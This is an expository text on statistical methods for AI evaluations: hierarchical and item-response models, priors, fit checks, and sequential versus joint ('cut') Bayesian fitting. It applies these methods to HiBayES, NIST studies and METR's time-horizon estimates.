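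A model is identified if different values of its unknowns would produce different patterns of data. The model in the table above sets the mean ability to 0, which fixes the zero of the ability scale, and gives aᵢ − dⱼ a coefficient of 1, which fixes the unit. If each task had its own discrimination, doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination would change no prediction. The analyst would then have to fix the unit another way, such as by setting the standard deviation of the abilities to 1.

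Human completion times can make this arbitrary scale meaningful. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted a two-parameter model to results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, then regressed log human time on estimated difficulty for METR's tasks. Each unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time, and the regression explained 81% of the variance in log time. The difficulty estimates did not depend on human times, which were used only in the regression.

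The relationship may not be as close elsewhere. NIST found only a weak relationship between question writers' difficulty labels and estimated difficulty for 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. One likely reason is that GPQA-Diamond questions are all hard, while METR's tasks take people anywhere from a second to more than a day. NIST points out that the labels may also be inaccurate.

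If every system fails a task on every run, the marks put a lower limit on its difficulty but no upper limit. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded tasks that no model had solved from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, which also removed the hardest tasks. A model that includes human times can keep these tasks, because a task's human time makes extreme difficulties less plausible. The upper end of the estimate then depends heavily on the assumed line relating human time to difficulty and the assumed scatter around it.

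We can compare results across benchmarks only if the benchmarks have systems or tasks in common. If one group of models attempted only easy tasks and another attempted only hard ones, we could not tell from their scores which group was more capable. In the data used by Hardy and colleagues, nine models appear on every benchmark, and one scaffold appears on eight of the nine. Hardy and colleagues warn that when two parts of a dataset share no systems or tasks, priors can still produce an estimate, but that the data do not support the comparison.

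Estimating the grader's error rates usually requires human labels, because the marks alone can't distinguish grader errors from system errors. If systems pass 95% of runs on trivially easy tasks, the grader may be failing 5% of correct runs, or the systems may be making mistakes 5% of the time. Estimating κ also requires repeated runs of the same task.

### Priors when groups are few

A prior matters most for unknowns that the data barely inform, and the spread between groups, τ, is often one of them. Two domains provide only one difference from which to estimate τ. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a framework for hierarchical Bayesian evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute, analysed two domains with a half-normal prior of scale 0.1 on τ. This prior, the positive half of a normal distribution, puts 95% of its probability on spreads below 0.2 in log-odds.

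The data easily outweigh such a prior when there are thousands of questions, but may not when there are few. Suppose a system answers 9 of 20 questions correctly (45%) in one domain and 17 of 20 (85%) in another. An approximate calculation with the same prior gives pooled estimates of about 63% and 65%, so the 40-point gap almost disappears. With a half-normal prior of scale 1, the same data give about 50% and 78%, although both priors could pass for reasonable defaults.

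When there are few groups, analysts should repeat the fit with several plausible priors and report how much the estimates change. Results from earlier systems can provide a better-informed prior if the new system is likely to vary between domains in a similar way. If there are only two or three domains and the analyst has no such information, separate estimates may be easier to defend than pooled ones.

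A prior can also hide the fact that the data don't identify a parameter. One of the models in *HiBayES* adds together an overall mean for systems, one for difficulty levels and one for tasks, each with its own prior. Only the sum affects the predictions, so the priors determine how it is split among the three means. This doesn't harm comparisons between systems, but the separate means have no useful interpretation.

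### How to check a fit

The analyst can run the first check, a prior predictive check, before using any results. The analyst simulates data from the priors alone and judges whether the data look plausible. In the two-domain model above, a half-normal prior of scale 0.1 implies that gaps between domains typically have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points for a system that scores around 50%. The actual gap in the *HiBayES* data was 37 points. Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, and checking the gap between domains could have shown that this prior was too narrow.

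Simulated-data recovery tests whether the design lets the analyst estimate the quantities of interest. The analyst chooses values for all the unknowns, simulates a dataset with the same systems, tasks and numbers of runs as the real one, and fits the model to it. Over many repetitions, the 95% intervals should contain the chosen values about 95% of the time. If the posterior for the grader's sensitivity is as wide as its prior, the design provides almost no information about that sensitivity.

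*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) simulated six agents of increasing ability on 250 tasks to examine a test for whether a judge's errors depend on the agent. When they did not, the planned test gave a false alarm in about 5% of simulations. In another scenario, the judge's chance of passing a failed run on a typical task rose from 10% for the weakest agent to 23% for the strongest, and the test detected this in 82% of simulations. Comparing only two neighbouring agents rarely revealed the problem, so the analysis had to combine several pairs. A calibration study with too few agents or labels could easily miss a judge that favours stronger systems.

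Recovery on simulated data shows that a method works if its assumptions are true. A posterior predictive check tests those assumptions by simulating new datasets from the fitted model and comparing them with the real one. The comparison should use a feature that matters and the model could get wrong. For agent evaluations, a good choice is the share of tasks on which all of a system's runs have the same result. A binomial model may match the average score perfectly and still predict far too few of these tasks.

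To test a model by held-out prediction, the analyst fits it to part of the data and scores its predictions for the rest. The held-out data should match the model's intended use. If the analyst holds out only some runs of a task, the model can predict those runs well even if human time is useless as a guide to difficulty. Holding out whole tasks tests the line from human time to difficulty, and holding out whole benchmarks tests whether ability carries over to other kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates with outside benchmarks, and whenever an outside benchmark shared tasks with one in their data, they removed the overlapping benchmark from the fit.

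Analysts must also check that the MCMC software has explored the posterior properly. Luettgau and colleagues run four separate chains of draws, discard the first 2,000 draws from each and keep the next 2,000 to 4,000. If the chains settle on different values, the results are unreliable. Agreement between chains shows that the software has fitted the model properly, but the model may still describe the evaluation poorly.

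### What the HiBayES examples found

Luettgau and colleagues applied their framework to three examples. In one, they estimated the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in 2024, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model gave estimates of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A conventional t-test also found very strong evidence of a difference (t = 27.3).

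In this example, pooling made little difference to the uncertainty in either domain. For coding, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points, or a 95% interval of about 44% to 50%, which is nearly the same as the hierarchical one. The paper's warning that conventional error bars were much narrower than the model's intervals is based on comparing bars that show one standard error with intervals that cover 95% of the posterior.

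Averaging all the questions gives an overall score of about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains, at roughly two thirds. The scores differ because they estimate different quantities, one weighting each question equally and the other weighting each domain equally. A plain average of the two domain scores would also give about two thirds, though Luettgau and colleagues argue that its standard error would be unreliable.

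The next example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI's GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. Conventional tests and the hierarchical model both put GPT-4o ahead on the coding benchmark DS-1000 and the reading benchmark BoolQ. On DS-1000, the hierarchical model's intervals were 34% to 40% for Claude and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o. Neither analysis took into account that the systems answered the same questions. A model with an effect for each question would have done so, and would probably have estimated the differences more precisely.

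The paper also suggests calling two systems equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's, a rule analysts should avoid. If two systems each pass 10 of 20 unrelated tasks, both have intervals of about 30% to 70%, but the 95% interval for their difference still extends about 29 points in either direction. It is better to calculate the posterior for the difference directly, then use it to find the probability that the difference is too small to matter.

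The last example is closest to current agent evaluations. It used 11,650 runs by four models (OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants. Each task had up to ten runs in each setting, and most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1. Luettgau and colleagues compared statistical models by WAIC, which estimates how well each would predict new data. They found that a beta-binomial model fitted better than a binomial one with the same predictors.

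In the beta-binomial model, more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones. The paper also cites as evidence that effort matters the fact that this model beat a binomial model without an effort term. Because those models also differ in their distributions, a cleaner test would compare two beta-binomial models that differ only in the effort term.

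### Comparisons with simpler methods

The HiBayES examples used real benchmarks, where nobody knows the true capability, so they couldn't show whether the intervals had the right coverage. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, combined simulated data with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). It compares simple averages with generalised linear mixed models that include random effects for questions and other groups.

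The mixed models gave similar estimates to simple averages for success on the wider population of questions, but with narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, treating every question's result as a single observation gave the widest intervals. Averaging repeated runs of each question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. In simulations where the true population success rate was known, Keller and colleagues found that mixed models could estimate it correctly while measuring its uncertainty more efficiently.

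NIST adds the condition that the model must be "well specified", because the extra precision comes partly from assumptions about how questions and systems vary. If those assumptions are wrong, the narrower interval may be too narrow. Simple averages depend on fewer assumptions, so a large disagreement between the two methods is a warning that the model's assumptions may be wrong. Repeated runs and a suitable simple average already give valid intervals for success on the fixed questions alone.

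Mixed models also separate variation between runs from variation between questions, which an average score does not show. The AI models tested scored about 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other with questions about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across runs of the same question, but their success varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore be more useful for the logic questions, and extra questions for the table problems.

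*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares four ways of calculating uncertainty: an ordinary confidence interval that ignores grouping, a bootstrap that resamples individual questions, a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, and a hierarchical Bayesian model implemented in the HiBayES software. It compares them on two question-answering examples and one agentic benchmark, where it also examines how they behave with less data.

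Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates of performance, which could create false differences between systems. The group bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model was the most stable of the four methods, and its estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the group bootstrap's.

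A stable estimate is useful when runs are expensive, but it may not be accurate. A pooled estimate with a λ of 0.25 moves only a quarter as far as the raw result when the data change, whether or not the value it is pulled towards is right. A fair test compares estimates from a few runs with results from many more runs of the same system. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) did this for a related model, which describes the tasks' chances of success with a mixture of beta distributions. With five runs per task, the model's estimates closely followed a reference based on 80.

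## When is it better to fit the stages in sequence?

In a joint fit, one faulty stage can distort estimates from a stage that would have been accurate if fitted alone. A sequential fit keeps faults in later stages from affecting earlier estimates, but later data can't improve those estimates either. Some sequential methods also fail to carry the uncertainty in earlier estimates into later stages.

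Suppose experts score 100 of a system's runs and an automated judge scores 1,000 others. Each score has a variance of 1. The experts' scores average 0, and the judge's average 1 because the judge is biased upwards. Stage one estimates the system's true mean score, θ, from the experts' scores. Stage two uses that estimate to find the judge's bias, b, which evaluators might need to correct the judge's scores of other systems.

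### How to pass an estimate to the next stage

The simplest method, plug-in estimation, puts the best estimate from stage one into stage two and treats it as exact. The estimated bias is 1 − 0 = 1, with a standard error of √(1/1000) ≈ 0.03. This ignores the uncertainty in the experts' average, which has a standard error of √(1/100) = 0.1. The bias is a difference between two averages, so its standard error should be √(0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.105, more than three times the reported figure.

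The economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel published a correction for this in 1985. It keeps the plug-in estimate but changes its variance to

V₂ + D²V₁ + 2DC.

V₁ is the variance of the stage-one estimate, and V₂ is the variance the stage-two estimate would have if the stage-one estimate were exact. D is the change in the stage-two estimate when the stage-one estimate rises by one unit. An analyst can find D by changing the stage-one estimate slightly and refitting stage two. C is the covariance between the errors of the two stages. In the example, D is −1, and C is 0 because the stages use different runs, so the variance is 0.001 + 0.01.

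If the experts and the judge had scored the same 100 runs, with a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, leaving out C would more than double the standard error. V₁ and V₂ would both be 0.01 and C would be 0.008, so the variance would be 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.016 = 0.004 and the standard error would be 0.063. Without C, the standard error would be 0.141. *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob, 2021) sets out a general version for many parameters, which gives the right large-sample variance even if the model for either stage is wrong.

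Bootstrapping the whole chain avoids the algebra. The analyst resamples the runs, refits stage one, refits stage two with the new stage-one estimate, and repeats this hundreds of times. The spread of the final estimates then includes sampling error from both stages. When the stages share runs, both must be fitted to the same resample. Pompe and colleagues give each observation a random weight instead of resampling, and prove that in large samples the intervals have the right coverage for the value that the sequential method would reach with unlimited data. That value may differ from the truth if a stage is biased.

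Another method passes on many draws from the stage-one posterior instead of a single estimate. The analyst repeats stage two for each of M draws and averages the results. Donald Rubin's formula for the total variance is

U + (1 + 1/M) × B,

where U is the average variance that stage two reports and B is the variance of the stage-two estimates across draws. With 20 draws, the example gives about 0.001 + 1.05 × 0.01 = 0.0115, or a standard error of 0.107. Statisticians call this multiple imputation when the draws fill in missing data and plausible values when they represent people's abilities, or systems' capabilities in Zhu's price index. Each draw should contain a value for every task or system at once. Drawing them separately would lose any error that they share.

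The cut posterior is the fully Bayesian form of the same idea. For each draw of θ, the analyst makes one draw of b from its stage-two posterior, so the distribution is

cut posterior = P(θ | stage-one data) × P(b | θ, stage-two data).

The joint posterior has the same second factor, but its first factor is P(θ | all data). The two posteriors differ only in whether the stage-two data can change the estimate of θ, which is why statisticians call fitting the stages in sequence "cutting feedback". Lipman and Rodriguez (2024), in *On Data Analysis Pipelines and Modular Bayesian Modeling*, adapt a proof that, of all distributions that leave the stage-one posterior unchanged, the cut posterior is the closest to the joint posterior by a standard measure.

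For each stage-one draw, Lipman and Rodriguez ran a separate chain of 200 stage-two steps and kept its last value. The chains don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) report in *Better together?* that earlier attempts to take a shortcut and sample the cut posterior in a single chain produced the wrong distribution.

A cut posterior keeps the uncertainty from both stages but treats their errors as independent. In one simulation, Pompe and colleagues estimated a mean in stage one and a slope in stage two, and tested a case where the errors were correlated and the outcome varied more than the model assumed. The 95% intervals from a close approximation to the cut posterior contained the target slope 90% of the time and the sum of the mean and slope 84% of the time. The weighted bootstrap intervals contained each target 94% of the time. In other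 designs, such as the one with 100 shared runs, the cut intervals would be too wide.

### Why shrunken scores cause trouble later

The first stage of an evaluation often produces estimates that partial pooling has pulled towards a mean. These are good estimates of individual systems' capabilities, but they can be misleading when used as data in another model.

Suppose true capability varies between systems with a variance of 1, and raw scores have an error variance of 1. Pooling halves each score's distance from the mean, so the pooled scores have a variance of 0.5, and their posterior variance is also 0.5. An analyst who mistakes the pooled scores for raw scores with an error variance of 0.5 would subtract 0.5 from 0.5 and conclude that the systems do not differ. If the raw scores had an error variance of 0.25, the same mistake would give an estimated true variance of 0.6 instead of 1.

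Using pooled scores as the outcome of a regression flattens the slope. If the pooling model ignores a predictor and pulls every score a fifth of the way towards the overall mean, the estimated effect of that predictor shrinks by a fifth. Uneven pooling is worse because it pulls the scores of the systems with the least data furthest, which can distort the shape of a relationship.

When capability is the predictor, pooled scores can give the right slope, since pooling is then the same as regression calibration. Draws from the pooled posterior bias the slope toward zero, which is the bias that Zhu acknowledged in the price index. In the software-team example, with a true slope of 10 and a reliability of 0.8, the draws have the correct variance of 1, but their covariance with the hours saved is only 0.8 × 10 = 8, so each set of draws gives a slope of about 8. A cut posterior gives the same slope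 because it uses the same draws, so passing uncertainty forward does not correct the attenuation.

Researchers in educational testing usually solve this by including the later variables in the model that generates the plausible values. That restores the slope by letting later data influence stage one, which a cut is meant to prevent. Alternatively, analysts can publish the unpooled estimates from stage one with their standard errors, so that each later analysis can pool them once, in a way that suits its question.

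### One joint fit with two priors

To fit the expert and judge example jointly, the analyst needs priors for θ and b. Let θ have a standard normal prior, and let b have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance v. There are then three sources of information about θ, and the joint estimate is their average, weighted by precision (one over the variance):

- the prior, with mean 0 and precision 1;
- the experts' scores, with mean 0 and precision 100;
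- the judge's scores, with mean 1 and precision 1/(v + 0.001).

The judge's precision includes v because an unknown bias shifts all 1,000 scores together. If v is 0.01, the precision is 1/0.011 ≈ 90.9, and the joint estimate is

90.9 / (1 + 100 + 90.9) ≈ 0.47.

If v is 1, the precision is about 1, and the estimate is 1/102 ≈ 0.01. The cut estimate is 0 in both cases because it uses only the prior and the experts' scores.

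| Fit | System's mean score, θ | Judge's bias, b |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, v = 0.01 | 0 ± 0.20 | 0.91 ± 0.06 |
| Cut, v = 0.01 | 0 ± 0.20 | 0.91 ± 0.19 |
| Joint, v = 0.01 | 0.47 ± 0.14 | 0.48 ± 0.14 |
| Plug-in, v = 1 | 0 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.06 |
| Cut, v = 1 | 0 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| Joint, v = 1 | 0.01 ± 0.19 | 0.99 ± 0.20 |

The ranges are 95% intervals. With v = 0.01, the joint fit has the narrowest interval for θ, but its estimate is badly wrong. That prior gives the bias a standard deviation of 0.1, so a bias of 1 is ten standard deviations from its mean. The model therefore attributes about half of the disagreement to the system, which implies that the experts' scores were off by chance. Even a million scores from the judge would leave the estimate at about 0.50, because the prior limits the judge's precision.

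Both joint fits use the same data and equations, so the wrong prior causes the harm, not the joint fitting. But the safe prior, v = 1, also removes nearly all the benefit, because the judge's 1,000 scores then add only as much information as one extra expert score. The judge's scores can improve the estimate of θ only if the analyst has good information about the bias, such as runs that both the experts and the judge have scored.

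If the tight prior were correct, the joint fit would be clearly better. The experts alone would need 191 scores instead of 100 to match its interval of ±0.14. If the true value of θ is 0, the joint fit with v = 0.01 has a smaller expected squared error than the cut fit when the judge's actual bias is below about 0.17. Above that level, the error from the bias outweighs the gain in precision.

### What studies of the choice found

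Liu, Bayarri and Berger introduced the biased-data example in 2009 as a warning about joint models. Jacob and colleagues used a version of it to test a rule for choosing between fits. Each fit predicts the trusted data one observation at a time, and the rule chooses the fit with the higher sum of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. Their simulated data had means of 0.06 and 1.04, and the bias had a prior variance of 0.01. The fit to the trusted data alone scored −144.5. The joint fit, which included the biased data, scored −165.0, so it gave the trusted data a probability about 800 million times smaller.

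This rule can also distinguish a bad prior from a harmless one. For means of exactly 0 and 1, the joint fit scores 21.5 below the experts' data alone with v = 0.01, but 0.1 above with v = 1.

However, joint fits often predict the later data better. On the 1,000 biased observations, the joint fit scored −1,423 and the cut fit scored −1,443. Those data depend only on the sum θ + b, which the joint fit estimates correctly even though its estimates of θ and b are both wrong. Jacob and colleagues therefore recommend first choosing the estimate of θ that best predicts the data from the stage that defines θ, then comparing predictions of the later data only among fits that keep that estimate.

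The rule also favoured cutting in an epidemiological example that related infection rates to cancer rates in 13 countries, and in a simulation of a treatment with no effect. In the simulation, stage one estimated each person's chance of being treated, and stage two used those chances to estimate the effect. The cut and plug-in estimates were close to zero, while the joint estimate was too low.

The remaining example has 30 groups of ten observations. One group's mean was 10 and the others' were 1, but the model assumed the means came from a normal distribution centred on 0. The joint fit greatly overestimated the variance within the outlying group, and so mostly treated the outlier as noise. The cut fit first estimated each group's noise from the scatter within the group, then estimated the means, and it recovered both the noise and the means. An evaluator can likewise estimate run-to-run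 noise from repeated runs before pooling systems or tasks.

Jacob and colleagues took these examples from papers that had used them to argue for separating the stages. The results show that the rule can detect a harmful joint fit, but not how often joint fits are harmful in practice.

Lipman and Rodriguez studied a chain closer to an evaluation pipeline, in which the quantities estimated in stage one are the outcomes modeled in stage two. They derived exact results for two linear regressions with known variances. If the variances are correct, the joint estimate is the most precise of all unbiased linear estimates. The plug-in and cut methods give the same, somewhat noisier estimate, which does not depend on the assumed variances. The joint estimate does depend on them, and it can become noisier than the plug-in and cut estimate if the analyst gets the ratio of the two variances badly wrong.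 The cut interval is as wide as the joint interval, but the plug-in interval is too narrow. All three methods nearly agree when the noise in stage one is small compared with the scatter in stage two.

The plug-in interval is too narrow here because the analyst knows the true scatter in stage two. In an ordinary regression, the analyst estimates the scatter from the noisy scores, so the residuals already include the stage-one noise if it is independent between systems. Adding that noise again would make the interval too wide.

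The same paper applies the methods to votes in 21 terms of the US House of Representatives between 1973 and 2014. Stage one is an item response model, with legislators in place of AI systems and votes in place of tasks. It identifies legislators who show the same preferences on procedural votes as on the final passage of bills. Stage two tests which of 21 characteristics predict this consistency.

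For the 109th House, the joint fit selected 17 characteristics, while the plug-in and cut fits both selected the same three. In every other case, each method selected between zero and five. For three of the Houses, the joint fit also estimated that belonging to the majority party multiplied the odds of consistency by more than 100. Lipman and Rodriguez suspect that part of the joint model was wrong for these Houses. But nobody knows the right answer for real votes, and the agreement between the plug-in and cut fits is weak evidence because they share stage one.

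Plug-in estimation required a yes-or-no classification of each legislator, and changing the probability needed for a "yes" from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75 changed which characteristics were selected, with no clear pattern. The cut fit avoids choosing a threshold by passing the uncertainty on to the next stage. It also took less computation than the joint fit, whose sampler needed almost five times as many steps to give reliable results.

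Practical constraints can justify fitting the stages in sequence even when the joint model is sound. One team may own the human timings and another the runs, and privacy rules may stop them from combining the raw data. Under a cut fit, the first team only has to send its posterior draws. The second team can sometimes recover the joint posterior by weighting each draw by the probability of the later data given that draw. Jacob and colleagues warn that this works only if the feedback is mild. With v = 0.01, the joint estimate of 0.47 is almost five stage-one standard deviations from the cut estimate, so practically none of the draws would be near it.

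### Objections to cutting and a compromise

A cut protects stage one from errors in stage two, but it doesn't protect stage two from errors in stage one. If the experts were too harsh by 1 and the judge was right, the true mean would be 1, but the cut estimate would still be 0. We can tell from the data only that the two averages differ. The model attributes the difference to the judge because it includes a bias for the judge and none for the experts. Cutting also doesn't repair a faulty stage two. Lipman and Rodriguez consider it better to find and fix the fault, but add that this can be laborious or impossible.

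Another objection is that cutting wastes information when the later stage is only slightly wrong. Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, proved that in such cases the choice is between bias and variance. For the quantity that stage one estimates, the cut posterior has no bias in large samples but more variance, and the joint posterior has less variance but an unknown bias. They propose a compromise called a semi-modular posterior, which mixes the two:

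(1 − ω) × cut posterior + ω × joint posterior.

For a single quantity, the weight is

ω = (variance of cut − variance of joint) / (cut estimate − joint estimate)²,

with a maximum of 1, and with ω set to 0 if the joint fit has the larger variance. The mixture therefore relies on the joint fit when it is more precise and roughly agrees with the cut fit. In the example with v = 0.01, ω is 0.0047/0.224 ≈ 0.02, and the mixed estimate is 0.01 instead of 0.47. With v = 1, ω reaches its maximum, and the mixture is simply the joint posterior.

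Frazier and Nott tested the method on 100 simulated groups, one of which had an outlying mean, and estimated the noise within that group. They made the outlier less extreme as the number of observations per group increased. The table gives the average squared distance between posterior draws and the true value, multiplied by 100.

| Observations per group | Joint | Cut | Semi-modular | Average ω |
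|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,679 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 4.69 | 3.58 | 2.97 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 1.31 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The joint fit improved on the cut fit by at most about 11%, but in the worst case its error was over 800 times as large. The semi-modular fit matched or beat both in every row.

Frazier and Nott also proved that, when the later stage is slightly wrong, point estimates from the cut posterior are "inadmissible", meaning that another method (here the semi-modular one) never has a larger expected loss and sometimes has a smaller one. The proof is for large samples and normally requires the loss to depend on several quantities. It doesn't apply when the loss depends on only one, as in the simulation above, so an evaluator who reports a single score can't rely on the theorem.

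The semi-modular fit has two practical drawbacks. Its intervals don't have reliable coverage when the weight ω is above 0, and ω depends on the quantity of interest. In an analysis of ancient farming, Frazier and Nott found that ω was 0 for the main parameter but between 0.2 and 1 for five others in the same model.

### A test for evaluators

Before seeing the results, evaluators should decide which stage defines the quantity they want to estimate and which data they trust most. For a success rate, these might be expert-checked runs. They should then fit that stage alone and as part of the joint model, and calculate

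z = (joint estimate − stage-one estimate) / √(stage-one variance − joint variance).

If the joint model is right, z should usually be between −2 and 2. Econometricians call this kind of comparison a Hausman test. In the example, z is 6.9 with v = 0.01 and 1.0 with v = 1. Semi-modular inference would give the joint fit a weight of 1/z², capped at 1.

Evaluators can next check whether the later data improve predictions of the trusted data. They can divide the trusted runs into five parts, predict each part from the other four, and repeat this with the later data included. In the example with v = 0.01, including the judge's scores lowers the total log score by about 12. This check is useful when evaluators are estimating many quantities, such as the difficulties of 170 tasks, because it can show which tasks' predictions get worse when the later data are included.

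If either check fails, evaluators should look for the cause before choosing a cut. They can examine the later stage for a broken grader, add a bias term or widen its prior, and then rerun the checks. If the conflict disappears and the new prior is defensible on other grounds, the joint fit is safe to use. If nobody can find the cause, a cut posterior keeps the later stage from distorting the trusted estimate, and evaluators can use many draws or a whole-chain bootstrap to propagate that estimate's uncertainty to the later stage.

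Passing the checks means little when there is little trusted data. Suppose there are 10 expert scores, v is 0.01 and the judge's true bias is 0.5. The typical value of z is then 1.5, which would not raise an alarm, but the joint estimate is off by about 0.45. Frazier and Nott make the general point that standard tests can't reliably detect slight faults. With so little trusted data, evaluators should report both estimates, and the most useful next step is to collect more expert scores.

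Sequential fitting is a reasonable default when many later analyses will reuse the stage-one output, or when the meaning of that output must stay fixed, as with published difficulty ratings. A joint fit is better when trusted data are scarce and evaluators have tested the later stage separately. It is also better when a noisy capability estimate will serve as a predictor, because the cut posterior from a sequential fit makes the estimated slope too flat.

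## What did joint and sequential fits find in METR's time-horizon data?

METR estimates time horizons in sequence, from human task times to success curves to a trend line. It publishes the individual runs behind these estimates, so outside statisticians can compare its method with joint fits. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated task difficulty and system ability together. Moss found the same speed of progress as METR, but argued that METR's estimates of the task length that systems complete 80% of the time are ten times too high.

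### METR's method, step by step

Since early 2026, METR has used a suite called Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. To build it, METR added 73 tasks to the original 170 and removed 15. This raised the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR has timed people on only five of those 31. The other 26 ratings are estimates, as are 29% of the ratings in the whole suite.

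METR models a system's chance of completing a task as

P(success) = logistic(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the task's human time, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which governs how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to p and solving for t gives the horizon for any success rate:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope, β. At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the 50% horizon is h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4. Claude Opus 4.6 has an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, so its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.19 hours. With the same h and a β of 1, it would be three hours.

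METR fits h and β separately for each system by maximum likelihood, treating the human times as exact. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

The confidence intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap. The software draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then runs within each chosen task, and refits the curve to the resampled data. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. For Claude Opus 4.5, the January release of the new suite gave a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The bootstrap does not resample the human times, so the interval does not account for error in them.

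In a January note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction (METR, 2026). Errors in comparisons between systems are somewhat smaller, but Kwa advised against drawing conclusions from whether a new system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

METR's original trend line had a doubling time of 207 days, with a bootstrap interval of 166 to 240 days. For systems released since 2023, switching from the old task suite to the new one shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131. Time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

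Most of the new estimates fall inside the old intervals, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because the intervals describe how far results might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the old and new estimates measure slightly different quantities.

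### How much the shape of the curve matters

In March 2026, METR published a note by Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with the organisation, on how its modelling choices affect its time-horizon estimates. The note first describes a mistake in METR's software, which had been regularising the fits by subtracting a penalty for steep slopes from the log-likelihood. This made every curve too flat.

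The penalty made the 50% horizons of strong systems too long, because these systems succeed on most of the suite and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. It tended to make the 50% horizons of weak systems too short, and it generally lowered 80% horizons. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March, which cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

The logistic curve causes a second problem. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but systems occasionally fail them. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve gave it a 0.1% chance, but by only 0.7 if the curve gave it an even chance. The fit therefore flattens the whole curve, which gives these unexpected failures a higher probability.

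METR demonstrated the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

Barry then tried about a dozen alternatives. Some capped the chance of success at 99.5%, some used curves that allow more failures on short tasks, and some let local averages of the data determine the curve's shape. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most alternatives shortened the 50% horizons of recent systems, by up to 35%, and many lengthened the 80% horizons, by up to 100%.

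Barry compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting each system's results on it. A logistic curve with one slope for all systems predicted best. Barry had first tried pulling each system's slope towards the average, as in partial pooling, and found that the predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger, so a separate slope for each system added more noise than information.

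The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained on it. Leaving out the public tasks changed most systems' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Barry suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can change a time horizon.

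### Noise in the human times

Barry measured the noise in human times by comparing repeated timings of the same task and comparing researchers' estimates with later human timings. In Barry's model, the logarithm of a recorded time is the logarithm of the true time plus a normal error. The error's standard deviation is 0.78/√n for a task with n successful timings and 1.05 for an estimate. An error of one standard deviation is a factor of 2.2 for a single timing, 1.5 for four timings and 2.9 for an estimate. The noisiest times are concentrated among the longest tasks, which largely determine the horizons of the strongest systems.

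If this error is classical, it flattens the curve, and the effect on a system's horizon depends on where its results lie. Flattening tilts the curve around the point where the data fix it most firmly. Suppose a strong system's results clearly show a 75% success rate on two-hour tasks:

| Slope, β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.9 hours | 84 minutes |
| 0.6 | 12.5 hours | 74 minutes |

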